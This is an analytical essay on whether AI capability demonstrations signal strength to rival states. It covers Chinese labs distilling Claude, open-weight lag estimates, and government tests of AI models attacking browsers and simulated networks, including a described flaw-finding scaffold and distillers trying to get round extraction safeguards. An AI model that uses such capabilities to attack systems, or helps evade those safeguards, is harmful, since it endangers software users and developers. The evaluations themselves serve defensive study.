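Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and that other companies saw the same customers on their own services. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. In its post, Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying, so this progress does not show that the export limits have failed. The accusation may well be true, but the post provides better evidence that copying took place than of how much it contributed to Chinese progress.

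Counting exchanges does not settle this either. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say the companies extracted billions of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 15 billion would be about a thousandth of that. But a few good examples can have a large effect late in training. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model for 26 minutes on 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Its AIME score rose from about 27% to 50%, which suggests that 150,000 exchanges could matter a lot.

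### What copying leaves out

In the first careful study of imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

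Imitation worked much better in the later R1 and s1 experiments. The student models were larger and stronger to begin with, and the teachers' answers included their reasoning. A model that has already learned enough mathematics can apparently learn to use it from a small number of demonstrations. The limit that Gudibande and colleagues found remains, though. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li and colleagues found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from the long reasoning of a much stronger teacher. A follower still needs chips, data and skilled people to build a good model before it can copy a better one.

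Chips are the scarcest of these for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

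Distillation also changes what we can infer from a rival's own demonstration. If a Chinese model does well partly because it learned from Claude, its score is still sound evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence that its developer could have reached that level first. An American official should be just as worried about the model, but perhaps less worried that its developer will soon take the lead.

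### Four years and four months

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later. Soviet physicists had a stolen description of the American plutonium bomb and largely copied it, so the delay came mainly from having to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Their first production reactor did not start until June 1948. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which suggests that stolen secrets saved only two or three years.

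Britain is an even clearer case. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but Britain did not test one until October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans.

Followers in AI have been much quicker. The lower rows of this table use measurements from Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

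| Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First American atomic test, July 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 49 months |
| AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 6.5 months, and less accurate |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Best closed models, general ability | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best closed models, hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
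| Best closed models, hacking tasks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows measure slightly different things. The Soviet Union either had a bomb or did not, whereas AI followers are chasing a moving target. A one-month lag is also a larger gap in AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a developer four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. With a lag of 49 months, the leader could handle tasks almost 5,000 times as long as the follower's.

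A rival that watches an AI demonstration can reasonably expect to have something similar within a year. In 1945, neither the Soviet Union nor Britain could expect to have an atomic bomb that soon.

### What the lags measure

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. To test significance, Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them, a low threshold that favored open models. When it instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

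The average gap in the same data was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open-weight developer that improved only as fast as OpenAI did over that period would need more than eight months to match today's leader, even though its current model resembles a closed one from four to six months ago.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, draws a similar distinction, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, scored 51 and matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

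Public benchmarks probably also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a measured gap of four months into nearly eight.

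The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. The agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is encouraging but may be partly luck. CAISI tested one Chinese model, while Epoch AI used whichever open-weight model was best each day, and Interconnects points out that CAISI's choice of benchmarks, one of them private, strongly affects its result.

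Some errors instead make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Researchers who test an open-weight model often run it through an outside hosting company, which may not run it as well as its developer would. Interconnects also objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with very simple software rather than the harnesses that developers trained their models to use. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

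Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with leading models in practical use since R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its benchmark scores, but that the newest open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A follower can therefore match a leader's benchmark scores well before its model is as useful in practice.

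### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the measured distance depends on the task. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest models released for download. At its launch on 16 July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. It was ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that it also beat both leaders in a web design test. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

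In hacking, a demonstration had not helped rivals build the same thing. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, a model must turn a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. In the second, it must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

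| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. A hacker can discard the nine failures, so this result is more worrying than the averages suggest. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, called the model "still pre-Mythos", meaning it had not reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

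In its separate study of open-weight models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short hacking tasks and one almost seven months older on simulated networks. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI warned that it could not use this result to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

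Kimi K3's weak results fit that warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain them. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with serious attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples of such work but many of web design. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking, and nobody outside the company knows which explanation is right.

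### Does restricting access slow rivals down?

If the Decoder's explanation is right, a developer could extend its lead by keeping its best model, or at least its most dangerous skills, away from the public. Anthropic's later report gives some support to this. Infobae says that Zhipu first tried to extract hacking abilities from Fable, then gave up because the defences were too strong and turned to an older model. Anthropic also said that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%, though these are its own early figures. IBTimes UK reports claims that the Chinese laboratories responded by turning to OpenAI.

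Restricting access to a model can only stop rivals from using its outputs to copy it. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek still matched o1 in about four months because it had learned that the approach worked and had its own method. Announcing a restricted model gives rivals the same encouragement. A published account of what the model did may help them further, and outsiders repeated some of Mythos Preview's published findings with much smaller models.

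Two results from the autumn of 2026 suggest that restrictions on hacking tools may not hold rivals back for long. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, the testing company Vals found that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

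Three months before the Firefox result, Kimi K3 failed to take full control in any of its 41 browser tasks. The two results come from different browsers and different tests, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. They do show that an open-weight model could do this kind of work about half a year after Mythos Preview appeared, but not that it was as good at it as Mythos Preview.

Restricted models also make the lag harder to measure. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test results, so when a developer keeps its best system private, that system is missing from part of the comparison and open-weight models seem closer to the frontier than they are. If restriction works, the published lag may shrink even as the true lag grows, and a government that relies on the published figure could wrongly believe it has nearly caught up with a rival.

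## How did Claude Mythos Preview fare as a signal?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

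Anthropic was mainly addressing people who defend computer systems, and wanted them to act before other developers had similar models. But it also wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Officials in Beijing could read the announcement but could not try the model, so Mythos Preview is a harder test of AI demonstrations as signals than a model on public sale.

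### The evidence Anthropic offered

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The paper does not give the exact number of attempts for either model. According to a footnote, the target imitated one part of Firefox without the sandbox, the barrier that confines an attacker who gets in. The result is good evidence of a large improvement over Opus 4.6, but it does not mean that 181 attacks would have worked on a real browser.

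Another comparison left less room for picking the best of many runs, because Anthropic's researchers ran each model only once at each of about 7,000 points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They reported how badly each model could make the software fail. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. However, Anthropic ran and marked the test itself.

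Carlini and colleagues also disclosed what the search cost. Their best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The researchers warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. A rival who heard only that figure could underestimate the cost of such a search by a factor of 400.

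Most of the evidence stayed secret. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious software flaws, but it withheld the details of more than 99% of them because, it said, maintainers had not yet fixed them. Outsiders had to judge them all from a few examples that the company chose. Anthropic also released hashes, digital fingerprints that let others confirm later that a file existed on a given date, for fifteen unpublished documents. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the hashes proved nothing about the contents, since the files could be empty. Publishing all fifteen documents would confirm those examples, but not the thousands of other flaws.

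### Did the promised disclosures follow?

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days. It published one after 45 days, on 22 May, together with a dashboard of its disclosures. By that day, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had been fixed, according to the dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

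Anthropic had promised to replace each hash with the document behind it no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's owner. For flaws reported by launch day, that meant by 20 August. On 17 July, still within the deadline, the list contained only hashes, and it is unclear whether Anthropic replaced them on time. The dashboard has its own list of hashes, but they are of a longer type, so nobody can match them to the April hashes by comparing the two lists.

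By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of the flaws had been repaired. The share known to be repaired had doubled from 6% to 12%. These totals cover all of Anthropic's models, so they overstate what Mythos Preview did alone. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2% real, but 3,225 of the reported flaws went to the software's maintainers without that review.

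The small number of repairs is weak evidence against Anthropic, because maintainers of open-source software are often short of time and many reports would overwhelm them whether the flaws were serious or trivial. VulnCheck, a security company, raised more specific doubts. In June it noticed that Anthropic's list of disclosures had not changed for nearly three weeks and omitted the only flaw given a public identification number in the original announcement. About five months after the launch, VulnCheck's audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that the dashboard showed 421 repairs while the detailed list showed 202. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but anyone could repeat its count.

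Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. In April, Anthropic had reported that its own contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best how people use it. If the maintainers are right, the number of serious flaws is little more than half what Claude's ratings imply.

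One of Garrity's objections seems weaker. He doubted Anthropic's claim, at the time, that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. But the 245 withdrawals were only 9% of the list, about what one would expect from a 91.4% rate, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same findings. Withdrawals outnumbered fixes mostly because the fixes were slow.

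The easiest evidence to check came in July, from a different field. Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two methods of protecting data. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so the company could publish everything. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic released two technical papers and code, and that one attack on a reduced version of its target should take under four hours on a large server. A hostile government could run that code and see the attack succeed, but it would still have to take Anthropic's word that the model had done most of the research.

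### The British government's test

AISI could test the model directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model's attack on the same simulated company network where Kimi K3 later failed in nine of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

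A true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes in ten attempts. Because nobody was defending the network, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office network on the way.

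In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this stronger version as the one that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. AISI's April result therefore probably understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic had announced.

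A Chinese official had reason to discount these tests, because Anthropic chose to give AISI access and Britain is an American ally. Suppose the official thought there was a 5% chance that AISI would have reported such a result even if the model had no special ability. The likelihood ratio could then never exceed 20, however clear the test was. If the official began 20% confident that the model had special ability, the report could raise that to 83% at most. This limit would not apply to a British official who trusted AISI completely.

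### Could smaller models have done the same?

AISLE, a company that finds software flaws with a mixture of AI models, gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a flaw Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, where one small open-weight model reconstructed the whole problem and another classed the code as robust. Fort concluded that a developer's advantage lies in the system around the model, which is the kind of product AISLE sells, and not in the model.

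The models had a great deal of help, because somebody had already found the right piece of code and told them what it did. Two days after the launch, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after the code had been repaired. AISLE then tested six models three times each on both versions. All six reported the flaw in the broken code every time, but three also reported it in the repaired code every time, so a report from those three has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only one model was right in every run. Fort published these results himself and said his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit such a flaw on their own.

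Searching a whole codebase is harder than inspecting a suspicious passage. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this with five models, including Opus 4.6 and two from Chinese developers. Each model had eight attempts at each of two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Given the complete file, the models produced no fully correct account in 80 attempts, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. Given only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of that flaw's three components every time.

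Semgrep's result counters AISLE's but does not show that Mythos Preview was unique. Semgrep used a plain prompt, whereas Anthropic let its model run the software and test its guesses. Anthropic also needed about a thousand runs to find the OpenBSD flaw, so a model that fails in eight runs is not clearly worse. Semgrep also has a commercial interest, since its results favour first picking out suspicious code, and it sells tools that do this. A fair comparison would give older models and Mythos Preview the same software and the same budget. Anthropic's test at 7,000 points comes closest, but most outsiders could not repeat it because they lacked access to the model.

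Epoch AI's review in June separated finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could have caused this, but so could $100 million of free use, because a large budget would have found many flaws with older models too. At curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, only one of Mythos Preview's five findings was a real flaw, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools, possibly because those tools had left it little to find.

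Some of the public argument confused finding flaws with exploiting them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Mythos could still be a major advance at exploiting flaws, as Epoch AI concluded.

### How Chinese observers read the announcement

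Few of the Chinese commentators ChinaTalk translated in April doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes the mood as slightly grudging respect, even though some in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of the political views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This may be partly because many Chinese programmers already used Claude, despite the company's ban, and had seen for themselves what its earlier models could do. An anonymous security researcher was more careful, joking that half of his profession should jump in a river if everything in Anthropic's post was true.

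Other commentators saw a business move. An influential technology account took the price, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, as the start of a more expensive product line ahead of a stock market listing. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei collecting protection money from companies that wanted their systems checked. It also worried that if the best models were no longer sold, lagging companies could no longer train on the models' answers or even learn how they worked.

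These readings assume that the model was good enough to be worth paying for, but they do give a reason to discount the announcement. By Spence's reasoning, refusing to sell a product is a poor signal of its quality, even though it looks costly. Such a signal should cost the stronger sender less, but keeping a model off the market costs a company less if the model is mediocre.

Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were alarmed that Anthropic's partners would learn of flaws and repair them first. Anthropic had included no Chinese companies, which ran much of the same software and would have to look for the flaws themselves. The analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen. Their worry is reasonable for the period before a repair comes out, but once maintainers publish a repair for open-source software, Chinese users can install it too.

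Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with close ties to the government, gave a more political reading in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li called the partner programme an exclusive club meant to preserve American technological dominance, and argued that China urgently needed capabilities of its own. Li accepted the claims in full and went beyond the evidence, describing such models as powerful enough to penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and national defence, though AISI had tested nothing of the kind against real defenders. American intelligence made a similar leap in 1949, when it inferred from one Soviet explosion that the Soviets had a force of bombers ready to deliver atomic weapons. Li published the essay in English for an audience interested in relations with the United States, so it may better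 reflect what Beijing wanted Americans to hear than what its ministries believed.

### When other models caught up

OpenAI was close to matching Mythos Preview from the beginning. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as the early version of Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI, but clearly worse than the version that partners received.

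OpenAI has very probably surpassed Mythos Preview since. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both models broke into a much harder simulated network in every completed run, though its designers had not planted a route for attackers to find. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, five months after the Mythos announcement. AISI has yet to test Anthropic's models on this network, so there is no direct comparison. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

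Chinese claims to have caught up began in June. *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the security company 360 said its tools could rival Mythos, but it was unclear how outsiders could verify this. The same month, security researchers judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 level with Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted China would match Mythos by the end of the year.

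Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and the best evidence that it had caught up with Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave both models 410 attempts at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic wants governments to worry about open-weight models, which gives it a motive to rate GLM-5.3 highly. But the result also undermines Anthropic's claim to a lead, so it is more believable than a result that supported that claim would be.

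GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview at everything. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, and AISI's October estimate was six to seven months. By December a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview on one well-defined task, but nobody had shown that any Chinese model matched it overall.

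### Scoring the case

| Question | In April 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic fake or select the evidence? | Hard to fake, easy to select | Harder to select |
| Could a rival check it unaided? | Hardly at all | Partly |
| Did it reveal the method? | The search procedure, not the training | No important change |
| How long did the lead last? | Unknown | About four months on one task, longer on others |

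Anthropic could have faked a few of its findings by paying expert hackers and crediting the model with their work. A fix proves that a flaw existed, but not who found it. Thousands of reports to hundreds of projects would be much harder to fake this way. The partners also made fraud risky, since Google and Microsoft develop AI and would soon have noticed if the model was ordinary. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers. Selection was a bigger concern in April, when Anthropic chose the few flaws the public would see.

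On launch day, a distrustful government could check little beyond the few repaired flaws. It could confirm that these were real and had gone unnoticed for years. By November it could compare hundreds of public advisories with Anthropic's claims, as Garrity did, but it still could not test Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic widened access to its later Mythos models in October, but only for security professionals who qualified.

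Carlini and colleagues disclosed more about their method than they needed to. They described each step of their search software, which asks the model to rank files by how likely each is to contain a flaw, sends a separate copy of the model to each promising file, lets it run the program to test its guesses, and asks a final copy whether the result is real and interesting. Fort recognised this as very close to what AISLE and others already used, so the description probably taught experienced rivals little. Rivals could learn more from Anthropic's disclosure that it had not specifically trained the model to hack, and that the ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A rival could conclude that it needed only a better general model, not a special method for cyberattacks, but Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about how to build such a model.

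The lead looks longer if it is counted from when Anthropic first had the model rather than when it announced it. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before April, so GLM-5.3 appeared at least five months after Anthropic first had the capability. By then, Anthropic had also released the modestly stronger Mythos 5, in June.

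## Do AI showcases deter rivals?

By the end of 2026, even a suspicious government had good reason to believe much of what Anthropic had claimed about Mythos Preview, but this does not show that the model deterred anyone. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites a formula from Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, in which deterrence equals capability times will times the opponent's belief in both. Because the formula multiplies these factors, there is no deterrence if any of them is zero.

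The rival must also connect the threat to something it is doing or planning. The loss it expects from going ahead with an action is roughly

$$\text{expected loss} = p_{\text{can}} \times p_{\text{would}} \times p_{\text{this}} \times \text{harm}$$

Here *p*<sub>can</sub> is the probability the rival assigns to the sender having the capability. *p*<sub>would</sub> is the probability that a sender with the capability is willing to use it at all, and *p*<sub>this</sub> is the probability that a willing sender would use it in response to this particular action.

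In the earlier invented example, the rival gains 6 from the action and loses 10 if punished. If it puts the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, its expected loss from punishment is 1.44, so it goes ahead. A perfect demonstration would raise the first probability to 1, but the expected loss would still be only 2.4. If the sender instead made clear which action it would punish, raising the last probability to 0.9, the expected loss would be 4.32, still less than the gain of 6. The rival holds back only if the sender does both, which raises the expected loss to 7.2.

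The political scientist Martin Libicki studied displays of hacking ability in a report for the Pentagon. According to a summary by ClearanceJobs (2013), such a display shows that its owner has a capability, suggests that the owner might use it in a particular circumstance, and indicates that it would really hurt. A commercial AI launch can help with the first of these but does almost nothing for the others. A high score on a set of puzzle games shows a capability of some sort, but it doesn't show what a foreign government should avoid doing or how it would be punished.

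The sender is also a company, which cannot go to war, so a rival has to guess whether the company's government has access to the model and would use it. The launch gives the rival little help with this, because an American company with a new model to sell is about equally likely to launch it whether or not Washington wants to threaten anyone.

Showcases may still add to general deterrence, a standing caution about confronting a strong state that doesn't depend on any particular threat. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018), Libicki wrote that as long as other countries understand that the United States can carry out impressive cyberspace operations, the possibility of reprisal is inevitably part of American deterrence. He also saw weaknesses in relying on it. A foreign government that sees American companies leading in AI might similarly assume that American soldiers and spies have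 good AI tools, or could get them. This seems plausible but would be very hard to measure. A government could also feel this caution without being deterred from the one action that matters.

### Showing a weapon that depends on secrecy

Clandestine military capabilities, unlike tanks, may not work at all once the enemy knows about them, because they exploit a weakness that the enemy can fix. One example in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If the United States keeps such a capability secret, it deters nobody. If it claims to have the capability without offering proof, North Korea may not believe it. If it proves the claim, North Korea may find the weakness and repair it.

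*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020), by the same two political scientists, examines when a state should accept this risk. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it "can potentially be duplicated" and when they doubt that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. Long's explanation on a podcast from the journal *International Security* (2021) suggests that "duplicated" refers to the owner's other means of doing the same job, not to copying by the rival. An owner with several ways to get the same result loses little if a rival blocks one of them.

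| | Rival could fix the weakness quickly | Rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no other way to do the job | Keep it secret | Depends on the case |
| Owner has several other ways | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

The top left includes CANOPY WING, an American programme known from East German intelligence sources. It was allegedly meant to disrupt Soviet command systems in the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. It had other ways to gather such information, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. The United States could therefore expose Soviet lies about the shooting without losing much military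 advantage.

The same capability can move from one part of the table to another. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. US officials kept this secret because they had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and thought the Soviet Union could easily respond if it found out. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy revealed the secret. The Soviet Union then developed longer-range missiles so its submarines could stay close to home, and the United States took years to recover some of its tracking ability. By the 1980s US officials were confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever it learned, and admirals discussed the subject openly in testimony to Congress.

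Long judges these later disclosures fairly effective at influencing how the Soviet Union competed, by persuading it that American military industry was too far ahead to catch. That influence is valuable to a state in a long rivalry, but it isn't evidence that the Soviet Union abandoned a planned attack.

These conditions imply that a state should keep secret a single software flaw it hopes to use, because a rival could repair it within days. An AI model that finds flaws is safer to reveal, because its owner can disclose a few as proof and look for more. The rival can repair the disclosed flaws, but it has to find and fix the others first, probably with a comparable model, which followers have needed several months to build. In the best-known case, however, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview together with a programme to repair the flaws it found. This makes sense for protecting software, but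 it removes the flaws a state would need to make a threat.

A general lead in AI hardly fits the scheme, because it does not depend on a specific weakness in the rival. The rival's main response is to catch up. Long said that the two conditions were only a starting point, and Green and Long discussed the further problem of diffusion, the spread of a technology to others, with David Allison and Stephen Herzog in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). A rival that learns to hide its submarines removes a threat to itself, but one that copies an AI model also gains something it can use against the original owner. This is probably the larger drawback of a convincing AI demonstration, especially one that gives outsiders access to the model's answers.

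A state can reduce both risks by showing what a weapon does and hiding how it works. According to Green and Long's 2017 essay, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real, and allegedly fed Soviet spies false details. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among American successes in competing with the Soviet Union. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter stealth. This supports the claim that the secret survived, but it is little evidence that the aircraft made Soviet leaders more cautious.

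Like the developers of stealth aircraft, AI developers can hide their methods, but rivals may soon find their own way to the same result, as DeepSeek did with o1. The advantage from stealth lasted longer, partly because building an aircraft or an air defence system takes years.

Hiding the details also makes it easier to impress people with the wrong things. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships in the 1970s. Soviet ships looked invincible because their designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks in plain view. American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull, which was much better technology but made the ships look weak. A humanoid robot doing martial arts may likewise look more impressive than a program that sorts intelligence reports, regardless of which would matter more in a war.

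### Cyber weapons as a precedent

Hacking tools are the closest precedent for AI capabilities, since they are also software and outsiders cannot inspect them by satellite. In *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, Libicki (2013) started from the premise that deterrence works only if others have a good idea of the likely reprisals. He argued that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate, with no equivalent of a May Day parade or a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll. Displaying a specific capability also makes it harder to use, because the target will probably search harder for the flaw it exploits or find a way around it. Libicki added that displays could backfire if a rival misinterpreted them, and that their success depended on the rest of the sender's deterrent.

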